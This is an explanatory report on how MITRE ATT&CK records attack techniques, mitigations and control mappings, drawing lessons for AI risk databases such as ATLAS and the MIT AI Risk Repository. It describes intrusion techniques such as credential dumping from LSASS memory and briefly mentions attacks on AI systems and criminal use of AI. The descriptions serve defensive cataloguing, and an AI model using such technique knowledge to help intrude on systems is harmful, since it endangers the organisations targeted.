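# Lessons from cyber threat knowledge bases for AI risk databases

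## Cyber threat knowledge bases and AI risk databases

A cyber threat knowledge base is a curated public catalogue of how attackers break into computer systems and what they do once inside. Its maintainers publish it in numbered versions and link the entries to evidence and defensive measures. The best known is MITRE ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge). The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has offered it free of charge since 2015. Security teams use ATT&CK to describe intrusions in a common vocabulary, rehearse attacks on their own networks and find gaps in their defences.

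Several groups have since built AI risk databases, in the broad sense of structured public catalogues. Some list attacks on AI systems, and others list harms that AI might cause or has already caused. One copies ATT&CK's layout outright. The cyber catalogues are older, and their maintainers have had years to learn what happens when they try to record threats and defences side by side.

### One attack at four levels

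ATT&CK describes attacks at four levels of detail. Stealing passwords from a computer's memory is a common attack that MITRE often uses as an example in its explanations.

The top level is the tactic, the short-term goal that explains an attacker's action. Here the tactic is credential access, because the intruder already controls one machine and wants the logins for others. A technique is a way of reaching that goal. One technique for credential access is OS Credential Dumping, in which the attacker copies login material from where the operating system stores it. According to MITRE's *OS Credential Dumping* (2017), this material is normally readable passwords or hashes, which are scrambled forms of a password. The attacker can then use it to move to other machines and reach restricted information.

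Operating systems store credentials in more than one place, so the technique of credential dumping has several sub-techniques. A sub-technique is a more specific form of a technique, and each has exactly one parent. The sub-technique LSASS Memory concerns the Local Security Authority Subsystem Service, a Windows process. After a user logs on, Windows generates several kinds of credentials and holds them in that process's memory. MITRE's *OS Credential Dumping* (2020) explains that a user with administrator rights can harvest them there, or save the memory to a file and search it on another computer. Other sub-techniques cover other stores, such as the password files on a Linux machine.

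The last element is the procedure, the exact way a particular attacker carried out a technique. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the paper that sets out the catalogue's design, gives an example involving APT28, a hacking group that US prosecutors have tied to Russian military intelligence. The group uses PowerShell, a scripting tool that comes with Windows, to inject code into the LSASS process and scrape passwords from its memory. This procedure draws on three entries in the catalogue: PowerShell, Process Injection and LSASS Memory. Unlike a sub-technique, a procedure can fall under several techniques, because it records what an attacker did and real attackers do several things at once.

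The LSASS Memory entry lists nearly eighty procedure examples. In one, a group called Sandworm Team used Mimikatz, a widely available password-dumping tool, during the 2016 attack on Ukraine's electricity system. In another, a group called APT5 used the ordinary Windows Task Manager. The entry also lists seven mitigations, which are classes of measures that can stop a technique from working, and one detection strategy, which is structured guidance on recognising the technique in use. A recorded link between a threat and a defence is called a mapping.

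MITRE displays the catalogue as a matrix, with a column for each tactic and the techniques as cells. A technique can appear in more than one column if it serves more than one goal. For instance, scheduling a program to run at a fixed time helps an intruder stay on the machine, and some versions also give the intruder higher privileges. ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order, and a given intrusion may involve only some of them. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts ATT&CK on this point with the Cyber Kill Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides an attack into ordered phases.

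### A list for scoring an exercise

ATT&CK began largely as a tool for testing how well defenders could detect intruders. In 2010 MITRE set up the Fort Meade Experiment (FMX) in a section of its own working corporate network, where researchers could install sensors and try out ways of catching intruders. They assumed the attacker had already got in and aimed to notice the break-in sooner. In periodic exercises, one team played the attacker and another hunted for it. Strom and colleagues give the main measure of success as the question "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?"

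Answering that question requires a list of documented behaviour. The need for one seems to have become pressing during an exercise in 2013, which the project's leader recalled in Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital for cybersecurity*. The observers noticed that the attacking team was not acting like real attackers, but when they asked the team to change its tactics, they had no shared language to explain what they meant. They went back to data from actual attacks, and the exercise ended with an Excel spreadsheet of intrusion techniques. Strom and colleagues date the first ATT&CK model, which dealt mainly with Windows networks, to September 2013. MITRE released it to the public in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

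The attackers in the exercise planned their scenarios from the list, and the defenders measured their progress against it. This double use partly explains the level of detail MITRE chose for the entries. Strom and colleagues place ATT&CK between general models of an attack's phases, like the Kill Chain, and databases of malicious software and exploits (working methods of taking advantage of a flaw). The general models are too coarse to show a defender what to look for on a particular machine. The databases are precise, but they usually don't explain when or why an attacker would use an entry. A technique such as credential dumping is specific enough that a defender can match it with a countermeasure, and general enough to outlast any one tool. The catalogue's origin in the exercise also explains why it draws mainly on public reports of real incidents.

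MITRE then extended the catalogue beyond Windows, adding macOS, Linux and a separate matrix for mobile devices in 2017, cloud services in 2019 and industrial control systems in 2020. Version 20 came out on 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October list 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems, meaning organisations' ordinary networks and cloud services. The release also documents an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure and adds techniques that involve AI.

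The numbers of techniques and tactics in ATT&CK depend partly on editorial decisions, which also affect any percentage calculated from them. In 2020, MITRE introduced sub-techniques because some techniques were very broad and others described a single narrow behaviour. The reorganisation was meant to even them out and reduce their number to something manageable. The small difference between the current total and the 219 enterprise techniques reported for April 2018 in the design paper by Strom and colleagues (2018 edition) therefore understates how much the catalogue has grown in eight years. Similarly, the enterprise matrix gained its fifteenth tactic in April 2026 because MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (*Updates*, 2026), not because attackers had acquired a new goal.

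The common vocabulary has proved useful far beyond the original test network. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, used ATT&CK to classify the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found AI use under all 14 tactics it counted. Anthropic chose these accounts because it knew enough about them to map their techniques, so the result doesn't represent all misuse of its models. Other defenders can still compare it with their own reports without first having to agree on definitions.

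### Flaws, weaknesses and attack patterns

ATT&CK is easy to confuse with three other public catalogues. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists individual flaws in particular products, with one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the types of mistake in software and hardware that lead to such flaws. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* for CWE notes that one CWE entry can describe the root cause of many flaws listed in CVE. The Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC) lists the methods attackers use to exploit those weaknesses, chiefly in applications, whereas ATT&CK is "focused on network defense", according to MITRE's *ATT&CK Comparison*.

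In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly written site runs them. CWE lists the kind of programming error that allows this. If a researcher finds and discloses the error in one company's shop software, that flaw gets a CVE record. The method of attack is a CAPEC pattern. ATT&CK has no separate technique for SQL injection. Strom and colleagues treat it as a detail of a broader technique, Exploit Public-Facing Application. They reason that the intruder's purpose is to get in through an exposed program, and that the many variants of SQL injection do not call for fundamentally different detection or defence.

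A software maker can often fix the flaw in a CVE record by issuing a patch, which removes the flaw from every machine that installs it. Many ATT&CK techniques can't be patched. When APT5 used Task Manager to target the LSASS process, Task Manager was working as intended. Strom and colleagues likewise note that Process Injection is hard to mitigate because legitimate software relies on the functions that attackers abuse. Defenders can watch for such techniques or make them harder to use, but can't expect the next update to make the entries obsolete.

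### Three kinds of AI risk database

MITRE published the method behind ATT&CK partly so that others could reuse it. Strom and colleagues suggest it could be used for other technologies and for classifying hostile behaviour in other areas. AI is now one of those areas, although only some AI databases follow the ATT&CK pattern.

The AI risk database that follows ATT&CK most closely is MITRE's own ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. It is a matrix of attack tactics, techniques and mitigations that complements ATT&CK by covering attacks on systems that contain AI. One of its case studies concerns an attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, which MITRE (2023) estimates caused losses of more than $77 million. ATLAS also includes realistic demonstrations by red teams, people who attack a system to test it, so not every entry involves a criminal.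 In September 2025 the matrix held 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques under 15 tactics, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). A project called Secure AI has since added techniques, mitigations and case studies, along with a filter that sorts techniques by the strength of the evidence for them (Cunningham, 2026).

A database can also be built from documents. For the MIT AI Risk Repository, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and their partners extracted more than 1,600 risks from over 65 published frameworks and papers. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* describes potential harms ranging from discrimination and loss of privacy to systemic and catastrophic risks. Many of these need no attacker. A hiring system, for example, may discriminate even when everyone involved follows the rules. The repository also differs from ATT&CK in its evidence, since inclusion shows that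 someone has described a risk in writing, whether or not it has harmed anyone. The same team maintains a separate classification of mitigations so that users can match responses to particular risks.

Other databases collect incidents, with each entry describing an event. The AI Incident Database, which the machine learning researcher Sean McGregor helped launch, gathers reports of harm involving AI systems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor with a similar purpose. The MIT group also works with the AI Incident Database to classify incidents in which AI has already caused harm, which partly connects the group's list of possible risks to recorded harms.

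A single case could appear in all of these. The fraud against the tax authority is a case study in an attack matrix, an instance of a risk that some framework has surely named, and an event with a date and a victim. But a defender can learn different things from each entry. The matrix comes closest to showing where the attack might have been interrupted. An incident report can establish that the harm was real without including any information on how to prevent the next one, and a risk taken from a framework may have no victim or remedy listed.

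ATT&CK lists seven mitigations for dumping passwords from memory, so a defender who doubts one of them can try another. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that mitigation is not always possible, and in those cases the catalogue documents that fact. Such entries might seem like exceptions in a catalogue of intrusions into ordinary computer networks, but the maintainers of a database that extends to catastrophic risks from AI systems more capable than today's can't assume they will be. For some of those risks, researchers have proposed defences that nobody has shown to work, and for others there may be no serious proposal. The maintainers therefore have to decide what to do with threats that nobody knows how to stop.

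## How an attack technique is linked to a mitigation

Where a defence exists, ATT&CK links the attack's entry to the defence's entry. The enterprise matrix has worked this way only since July 2019. Before that, each technique's entry had a free-text mitigation field, as Strom and colleagues describe in the 2018 edition of their design paper, and the maintainers wrote whatever advice they had there. Each text belonged to one technique and shared its identification number, according to MITRE's *Mitigation Schema*.

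A technique called Compiled HTML File shows what changed. Compiled HTML files, which end in .chm, are Windows help files that pack web pages, images and scripts into one compressed file. Windows opens them with a program called hh.exe. MITRE's *System Binary Proxy Execution* (2020) explains that attackers hide malicious code in such a file and get a victim to open it. The old text, which survives as MITRE's *Compiled HTML File Mitigation*, suggested blocking downloads of uncommon file types that attackers have used before. It also suggested using application whitelisting, which lets a computer run only approved programs, to stop hh.exe from running on machines that don't need it.

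For version 5 of ATT&CK, MITRE split up the mitigation text of each technique and sorted the advice into 40 categories, each with its own number and page. For the technique Compiled HTML File, the advice about downloads went into Restrict Web-Based Content and the advice about hh.exe went into Execution Prevention, and the technique now links to both. Each link has a short note on how the mitigation applies to that technique, and these two notes repeat the old advice almost word for word. A technique can link to many mitigations, and vice versa.

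This let defenders start from the defence, though it taught them nothing new about help files. Several of the old texts mentioned multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but a reader had to search all the entries to find everything it helped against. Now the page for Multi-factor Authentication lists the techniques it addresses. In its account of the release, the security company Tripwire picked out this reverse lookup as particularly useful. A company that is thinking of paying for application control can look up which techniques it might help against.

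MITRE also used the change to delete advice. The team removed a mitigation wherever it didn't apply directly to the behaviour in question. Application whitelisting, which Tripwire describes as having been pervasive across almost all techniques, lost many of its mentions because the maintainers had been treating it as "a mitigation of last resort". Whitelisting does hinder many techniques, since it stops an attacker from running unapproved programs, but advice that appears everywhere can't help a defender choose. Keeping it would have made the new Execution Prevention page close to a list of the whole matrix. Some techniques presumably lost the only advice they had, although neither the attack nor the defence had changed.

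### What a link asserts

In the 2020 edition of the design paper, Strom and colleagues count a measure as a mitigation if it stops a technique or keeps it from having the outcome the attacker wants. They describe the list on a mitigation's page as the techniques it "potentially" covers. A link therefore means that a class of measure can stop a technique or prevent its intended outcome, provided the defender applies the measure as the accompanying note describes. The link does not show how often the measure works, which of the technique's procedures it works against, what it costs or whether anyone has tested it.

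For malicious help files, for example, MITRE links to Execution Prevention and recommends application control, which it called whitelisting until 2020. But in the same entry, MITRE warns that a malicious help file may get past application control on older or unpatched systems that don't account for programs run through hh.exe. The same file could therefore succeed at one company and fail at another, even if both truthfully report that they have Execution Prevention in place.

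The entry cites at least one source for each of its six procedure examples, which involve groups such as APT38 and OilRig, but none for its two mitigations. A reader can check that attackers have used the technique but has to trust the maintainers about the defence. Their judgement is probably sound here, because preventing a program from running also prevents it from opening a malicious file. A plausible argument is much weaker evidence for a measure such as user training, whose effect depends on how people behave.

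The data behind the website don't add any grading of the links. MITRE publishes the links in files that software can use to colour in the matrix. In the file for Restrict Web-Based Content, the links to Compiled HTML File and to stealing session cookies, which keep a user logged in to a website, both have a score of 1. The *Mitigation Schema* has an optional rating of the creator's confidence that a record is correct, but no field for how well the mitigation works.

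A mitigation linked to a technique can also address only part of it. Strom and colleagues explain that a technique inherits the mitigations of its sub-techniques. For example, Compiled HTML File is a sub-technique of System Binary Proxy Execution, which covers the abuse of several legitimate Windows programs. A mitigation listed for System Binary Proxy Execution may therefore work against the abuse of only one of those programs, and a defender who counts the whole technique as covered would be overstating their protection.

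### Few defences or coarse categories?

The number of enterprise mitigations has barely changed since the reorganisation, while the number of techniques and sub-techniques has grown by about two-thirds. Strom and colleagues counted 41 mitigations in March 2020. That July, MITRE (2020) counted 156 techniques and 272 sub-techniques, 428 in total. By October 2026, MITRE had 44 mitigations for 706 techniques and sub-techniques. The table compares these figures with those for the other two matrices.

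| Matrix | Mitigations | Techniques and sub-techniques | Attack entries per mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise, 2020 | 41 | 428 | 10 |
| Enterprise, October 2026 | 44 | 706 | 16 |
| Mobile, October 2026 | 13 | 125 | 10 |
| Industrial control systems, October 2026 | 53 | 104 | 2 |

MITRE may have added few mitigation categories because good defences are few and general, so new attacks mostly call for existing measures. For example, attackers keep finding new legitimate programs to abuse, but a rule that only approved programs may run applies to each of them. If this explanation is right, a few dozen well-run measures would give substantial protection against hundreds of techniques.

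The other explanation is that the categories are so broad that nearly anything fits. MITRE's *Enterprise Mitigations*, an earlier list of 42 categories, describes Update Software only as "Perform regular software updates to mitigate exploitation risk." Another category, Pre-compromise, covers any measure against what an attacker does before getting into the network. It groups defences by when the attack happens, so a defender can't learn from the name what to do.

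The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also publishes a countermeasure for malicious help files. *Block Execution of Compiled HTML (CHM) Files CM0046* recommends removing hh.exe from all machines, filtering the files out of email and configuring browsers not to open them. It also warns against relying on the file extension, which an attacker can change, and gives the four characters that such files begin with. An administrator could start work from that page, whereas the two notes in ATT&CK give similar advice but leave the reader to work out most of the details.

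The counts alone don't show which of these explanations is right, because editorial decisions affect the number of mitigations as well as the number of techniques. The matrix for industrial control systems has more mitigations than the enterprise matrix but about a seventh as many attack entries. The editors of the two matrices probably differed in how broadly they defined their categories, since it seems unlikely that factories have a wider range of possible defences than ordinary office networks and cloud services combined.

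Both explanations are probably right about different parts of the catalogue. Execution Prevention is a specific measure that works in much the same way against many attacks, whereas Pre-compromise is more of a grouping label. The categories work well as an index, but a defender who wants instructions has to read the note on each link or look elsewhere. MITRE seems to have recognised this. MITRE's *Exploit Protection* (2019), last modified in December 2024, now includes use cases and implementation steps, such as using an intrusion prevention system to block attacks on a known flaw until the official patch arrives. The earlier list had a single sentence for the same category. MITRE has made at least one category more useful without narrowing it, so the flat count understates the work done on defences.

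### From mitigations to controls

Most large organisations organise their security around a list of controls rather than ATT&CK's mitigations. Controls are safeguards that an organisation commits to putting in place and that an auditor can check. A leading list is Special Publication 800-53 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A manager who has implemented hundreds of its controls may still not know which attacks they stop.

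MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which does research with companies and non-profits, set out to supply the missing links between attacks and controls by using ATT&CK's mitigations to connect them. For example, to find controls for the dumping of passwords from Windows memory, the analyst starts with a mitigation, Credential Access Protection, and works out what it is meant to prevent. The analyst then studies each technique under that mitigation separately, including the sub-technique LSASS Memory. Next, the analyst checks whether each NIST control serves the mitigation's purpose and is relevant to the technique. Finally, the analyst reviews the candidate controls and records those that pass.

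The worked example for LSASS Memory ends with six controls. Two govern access and information flow, two require a standard configuration and secure settings, and two cover vulnerability scanning and system monitoring. All six are also listed for LSASS Memory's parent technique, OS Credential Dumping, even though analysts using the method are supposed to consider the two separately.

Each control is either linked to a technique or not, and the method defines no degrees of effectiveness. Analysts at the Center for Threat-Informed Defense wanted a simple foundation on which organisations could base their own decisions, and this simplicity let them map many controls and techniques. The Center's *NIST 800-53 Controls to ATT&CK Mappings* reports more than 6,300 links. Organisations that would otherwise have had to do this work themselves can concentrate on how the controls apply to their own networks.

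The links are very unevenly useful. In the version for the fifth revision of the NIST list, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense gives 1,075 links to 18 access controls and 946 to 8 configuration management controls, an average of about 118 for each configuration control. A defender worried about one technique learns little from finding it on such a long list, though the control may well be valuable, since a badly configured machine is open to many kinds of attack.

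Yes-or-no links can also mislead anyone who uses them to save money. Suppose a company has a list of fifty techniques and looks for the smallest set of controls that together are linked to all of them. Because every link counts the same, the search will favour controls with many links, regardless of how well they work. It will choose a broad control that makes thirty techniques slightly harder over a narrow one that reliably stops a single technique.

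The Center for Threat-Informed Defense does grade some of its other mappings. In its work on Google's security products, it considered whether Google Security Operations can raise an alert when an attacker abuses Mshta, a Windows program in the same family of techniques as hh.exe. It scored the link as "minimal" because the coverage was low or uncertain, and cited one of the product's published detection rules. The grade is an analyst's estimate, but readers can see that the analyst thought the protection was weak. Protection is easier to grade for a particular product than for a general requirement, which organisations can meet in many ways.

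The Center has since used its four-step method beyond the NIST list. *Cloud Security Built with ATT&CK* (Bergeron and Bah, 2026) describes more than 900 links from a catalogue of cloud security controls. One control requires cloud providers and their customers to test their applications automatically, for instance by scanning for passwords left in the code. Bergeron and Bah write that following the guidance for this control can mitigate "up to 20" techniques and sub-techniques. "Up to" is appropriate because a scanner mitigates nothing if nobody runs it or reads its warnings.

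### Gaps in a finer catalogue

MITRE has a separate catalogue of defences, D3FEND, which divides them more finely than ATT&CK does. MITRE's *ATT&CK Mitigations to D3FEND Technique Mappings* matches the ATT&CK mitigations Execution Prevention and Restrict Web-Based Content with four and seven D3FEND techniques respectively.

A defender who starts from Compiled HTML File and follows every link from one catalogue to the next will collect some measures that are irrelevant to the attack. One of the four matches for Execution Prevention is executable denylisting, which blocks named programs, as the advice about hh.exe recommends. Another is process segment execution prevention, which stops code from running in parts of memory meant for data. Both are reasonable matches for Execution Prevention as a whole, but the second does little against a legitimate program opening a help file.

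Seven of the 42 mitigations in the table have no D3FEND technique beside them. One is Do Not Mitigate, a category for techniques where a countermeasure might increase the risk, so there is nothing to match. The D3FEND team explains the other six blanks in comments. User training, threat intelligence programmes and the two mitigations that involve disaster recovery are outside the catalogue's scope. The team planned to cover the other two, source code hardening and vulnerability scanning, in future releases. Without these comments, a reader might take the blank beside Data Backup to mean that backups don't help.

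### Effects as testable hypotheses

A different group at MITRE tried to record how controls would affect an attack. *Cyber Resiliency Approaches and Controls to Mitigate Adversary Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures* (Bodeau, Graubart and colleagues, 2021) maps NIST controls for cyber resiliency, a system's ability to withstand and recover from attacks, to their effects on attack techniques. The group worried that engineers without such guidance would follow a standard list for compliance without asking what each control is for.

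Their mapping uses a fixed vocabulary of effects. At the top level, a control may redirect an attack, preclude it, impede it, limit its damage or expose it. Below these are more specific effects, which the group chose to be testable. If a control is supposed to contain malicious software, the software should reach only a specified set of resources. If it is supposed to delay a technique, a tester can measure how long the technique takes with and without the control. Bodeau and colleagues call these potential effects "testable hypotheses". By comparison, they note, "mitigate" in the Center's NIST mapping can mean that a control precludes an attack, impedes it or limits it, which are very different outcomes for the victim.

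The group acknowledges that the mapping rests on engineering analysis instead of observation and involves some subjective judgement. Including a control in a system's requirements doesn't guarantee any effect, because the effect depends on how people specify, implement and use the control. The group also considered only direct effects, and mapped techniques but not sub-techniques.

Bodeau and colleagues contrast their resiliency mapping with ATT&CK, whose contents they trace to operational experience and curated data. That describes ATT&CK's procedure examples fairly but fits its mitigations less well, at least in entries like Compiled HTML File, where the advice has no citation. The resiliency mapping is more transparent on this point, since it labels its claims about defences as untested.

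Measuring the effect that such a hypothesis predicts requires an experiment. For password dumping, a tester could run the same attack on two machines that differ only in whether they have the security control, and record whether the attacker gets the passwords and how long it takes. The result would cover only the procedures and configuration tested, and an attacker with another tool might do better. A catalogue could store these results beside its links, but somebody would have to run the experiments and repeat them as attacks and products change.

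### Keeping the links current

Even untested links take work to maintain, because MITRE updates ATT&CK twice a year and the owners of the control lists revise them on their own schedules. Bergeron (2024), in *The Best Defense is a Security Capability Mapped to ATT&CK*, gives the example of the Center's mapping of the security features in Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform. The analysts built the mapping for version 9 of ATT&CK, released in April 2021, and it stayed on that version for more than three years. In that time MITRE added 107 techniques and modified 480.

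Some modifications would not have broken a link, because under MITRE's numbering rules, adding a procedure example is enough to give a technique a new version number. But somebody has to look at each changed entry to find out whether the change matters. The old mapping also couldn't include the 107 new techniques. A user who looked one up would have found no AWS feature beside it, and could have told only from the version number that nobody had considered whether one applied.

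The mappings for other cloud platforms were also out of date. When Bergeron wrote, the mapping for Microsoft's Azure used version 8.2 of ATT&CK and the one for Google's platform used version 10, while ATT&CK had reached version 16. The Center updated the AWS mapping in under six weeks and promised a new mapping release every six weeks. It also built software to reduce the work of updating. One tool, ATT&CK Sync, lists the changes between any two versions, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025) had updated it for version 18 by November 2025. Yet the cloud mapping that Bergeron and Bah announced two months later used version 17.1, so it was already a version behind when it was released.

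For industrial control systems, MITRE has put some of these links inside ATT&CK itself. *Execution Prevention* (2019), the industrial counterpart of the enterprise mitigation, lists the corresponding controls from NIST and IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial systems. MITRE last modified the entry in October 2026. Users therefore don't need a separate mapping that can become outdated, but the maintainers still have to notice when the NIST or IEC controls change.

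## Entries with no known defence

Some ATT&CK techniques have no mitigation. In the 2020 edition of their design paper, Strom and colleagues use the absence of a link to a mitigation to record that mitigation may not be possible. They are stricter about detection and say that maintainers should state in the entry when defenders have no way to detect a technique.

An empty mitigation field is ambiguous, because it can have at least four causes.

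| Why the field is empty | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can't prevent the technique | An attacker rents a server | Watch for the attacker's next steps |
| Prevention would break normal use | An attacker lists the programs running on a computer | Keep the feature and monitor its use |
| Nobody has looked for a defence | The technique is new to the catalogue | Look for one |
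| A defence exists but isn't in the catalogue | A defender plants decoys for the attacker to find | Search other catalogues |

A company may overlook a simple fix if it assumes a technique can't be stopped when nobody has looked for a defence. It could also pay for a fruitless search if it treats a technique that can't be stopped as one nobody has examined.

### Explanations in the old entries

The free-text fields that MITRE used before July 2019 were better in this respect, because the maintainers could explain why a defence was missing. *Enterprise Attack*, a MITRE data file that contains many of the old texts, includes the one for Process Injection, in which an attacker makes a legitimate program run malicious code. MITRE wrote that this technique "cannot be easily mitigated with preventive controls" because it abuses design features of the operating system. Security products use some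 of the same Windows functions, so blocking those functions could disable the products too.

The same text also recommends several defences. Application whitelisting can stop the program that does the injecting. On Linux, a security module called Yama can let only privileged users call a debugging function that attackers use for injection. "Cannot be easily mitigated" therefore meant that defenders had only partial or burdensome options, not that they had none.

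Other old texts give different reasons. For Component Object Model Hijacking, which abuses the system Windows programs use to share components, MITRE warned that blocking changes might have unforeseen effects on legitimate software. MITRE's *Indicator Removal from Tools Mitigation* covers attackers who remove telltale features from their hacking tools. It explains that the attacker may have a second way into the network and can learn which tools the defender blocks. Blocking a tool therefore works only until the attacker finds out, alters the tool and tries again.

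In the current format, a technique with no linked mitigation has no note either, so the maintainers have nowhere in the mitigation section to explain why none is listed. MITRE has worked around this by creating mitigation categories that are not really defences.

### Mitigations in name only

MITRE's *Do Not Mitigate* (2019) defines a category for techniques where mitigation might increase the risk of compromise. Its main example is Execution Guardrails, in which malicious software checks that it has reached its intended target before it runs. For instance, a program meant for one company may stay inactive on computers outside that company's network. If defenders interfered with these checks, the program might run on computers where it would otherwise have stayed inactive. MITRE advises defenders to stop the attacker's tools at an earlier step and to look for malicious behaviour afterwards.

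One form of this technique is Environmental Keying, in which the attacker encrypts the malicious code with a key derived from features of the target's computer. MITRE gives a second reason for not trying to prevent it: attackers don't use a standard set of features, so in most settings a defender couldn't succeed. The category therefore mixes two of the meanings in the table.

MITRE broadened the description in December 2024. The longer version, which the security company Y-Security reproduces in *M1055 Do Not Mitigate*, also covers defences that would disrupt operations, such as patching a power grid's control system. MITRE suggests detection, monitoring or response instead. Many techniques, including Process Injection, could qualify under this wording, but the category still applies only to Execution Guardrails and its two sub-techniques.

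ATT&CK's mobile matrix also has a "Do Not Mitigate" category, with one example. An attacker uses a file named .nomedia to hide images or videos on an Android phone. According to Y-Security's *M1059 Do Not Mitigate* (2024), defenders should probably leave this alone because the file also has legitimate uses. The concern is that mitigation would disrupt normal use, although the category's definition refers only to mitigation increasing the risk of compromise.

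The data file for the enterprise category creates another problem. MITRE's *Do Not Mitigate (M1055)*, which is used to colour in version 19 of the matrix, gives all three of its techniques a score of 1, the same as for a real defence, and labels the colour "mitigated by Do Not Mitigate". A company that uses software to count its mitigated techniques could therefore include three that MITRE advises it not to mitigate.

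The same problem occurs on a larger scale with MITRE's *Pre-compromise* (2020). This category covers an attacker's preparations, such as researching the victim and acquiring servers, fake accounts and malicious software. The description, which MITRE last revised in December 2024, lists real measures, such as removing sensitive details from job advertisements and watching for web addresses that resemble the company's own. But the category is linked to more than eighty techniques, and in the note on each one MITRE writes that defenders can't easily mitigate the technique, or most forms of it, because the attacker acts outside the organisation's reach.

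For techniques that involve researching the victim, MITRE usually adds that defenders should limit the information available to outsiders. For the sub-technique of acquiring web domains, it suggests that a company can register domains similar to its own before an attacker does. For most other ways of acquiring resources, including obtaining AI tools, it offers nothing further. Someone who checked only whether the mitigation field was filled in would wrongly conclude that these entries contain a defence.

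The matrix for industrial control systems is clearer because it has a category called *Mitigation Limited or Not Effective* (2020). MITRE applies it to six techniques, most of which abuse ordinary system features. One is Screen Capture, which defenders might be able to prevent only by disabling functions that other critical applications need. For two techniques that involve a controller's record of its inputs and outputs, MITRE recommends defending against the steps that lead up to them. MITRE's list of 42 mitigations for the enterprise matrix has no equivalent category.

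MITRE used an even more informative format in PRE-ATT&CK, a separate catalogue of attackers' preparations that it merged into the enterprise matrix in 2020. Each entry had a field for whether common defences could detect the technique, answered "yes", "no" or "partial" with an explanation. The answer for studying a company's job advertisements was "no", because nobody can tell an attacker from an ordinary reader.

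The answer is "partial" for domain generation algorithms, which malicious software uses to generate many web addresses where it might contact its operator. Defenders can detect the practice but largely failed to block the addresses, which attackers generally registered less than an hour before use. A field like this for mitigations would let the maintainers distinguish a failed defence from one nobody has tried.

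### Defences outside the catalogue

MITRE has published defences against some techniques that it describes in ATT&CK as hard to mitigate. One such technique is Acquire Infrastructure, which covers renting or buying servers and other resources for an attack. *Mapping To Resource Development*, a page from MITRE's retired Shield catalogue, suggests using knowledge of an attacker's habits to look for new infrastructure. In D3FEND, MITRE matches the whole Pre-compromise category with decoys, such as a fake computing environment that an attacker might waste time on. Both measures could make a rented server less useful to an attacker, though neither prevents the attacker from renting it.

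Bodeau and colleagues went further in their work on cyber resiliency, writing "candidate mitigations" in the style of ATT&CK's own, including some for detection, and linking them to techniques. They state that these candidates are not part of ATT&CK and that they don't expect them to be added. Leaving them out may be reasonable, since nobody has tested their hypothesized effects. But a reader who sees only the ATT&CK entry can't know that another team at MITRE has proposed candidates.

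### Fifty-three techniques without a control

Rahman and Williams (2022), in *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques*, counted the gaps in a mapping between attacks and defences. They combined version 10 of ATT&CK with the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's mapping to the NIST list of controls. The data covered 298 controls, 188 techniques, 125 criminal groups and 544 pieces of malicious software. A typical link pairs a control that limits failed login attempts with the technique it mitigates, brute-force password guessing.

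Of the 298 controls, 101 were linked to at least one technique. The other 197 may still be useful, since the NIST list also covers matters such as fire protection that have little to do with ATT&CK. Of the 188 techniques, 135 were linked to at least one control and 53, or 28%, were linked to none.

Rahman and Williams say the 53 techniques with no known control are mainly for evading defences and discovering information about the target's systems. They include 19 of the 29 discovery techniques and 9 of the 40 for evading defences. They also include 16 of the 17 techniques for reconnaissance and resource development, the two tactics that cover an attacker's preparations. Rahman and Williams consider controls against these 16 practically infeasible because the attacker isn't yet operating on the victim's systems. Every technique for getting in, stealing credentials or sending data out had at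 least one control.

Attackers commonly use techniques that have no controls. System Information Discovery, in which an attacker looks up details such as a computer's operating system, appeared in the records of 42% of the attackers. File and Directory Discovery appeared in 36%. On average, about a quarter of the techniques an attacker used had no control.

Rahman and Williams also devised seven metrics for deciding which controls an organisation should adopt first. The simplest is technique coverage, the number of techniques a control is linked to. Adversary coverage is the share of attackers who use at least one of those techniques. Adversary technique coverage is the share of each attacker's techniques that the control addresses, averaged over all attackers.

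One of their examples shows how the metrics can disagree. In it, control A is linked to techniques 1 and 2, control B is linked to techniques 3, 4 and 5, and there are four attackers.

| Attacker | Techniques used | Share addressed by control A | Share addressed by control B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Second | 3 and 4 | 0% | 100% |
| Third | 1 and 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Fourth | 1 | 100% | 0% |
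| Average | | 62.5% | 37.5% |

Control A addresses at least one technique used by three of the four attackers, an adversary coverage of 75%, compared with 50% for control B. Control A also has the higher average in the table, although control B has the higher technique coverage, with three techniques to control A's two. If both controls work equally well, a company facing these attackers would do better to start with control A.

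Two more metrics measure how much of a tactic a control covers, one for a single tactic and the other averaged over all tactics. Another metric, control redundancy, is the average number of other controls linked to the same techniques. If it is low, a company has few alternatives when the control fails.

The last metric adds up the risk of the techniques that a control addresses. Rahman and Williams calculate a technique's risk by multiplying its likelihood (the share of attackers who use it) by its severity. Severity is C × e^(−h/8), where C is the number of tactics with which attackers combine the technique. For each of those tactics, there is some chance that an attacker who uses the technique does not combine it with that tactic, and h is the average of those chances.

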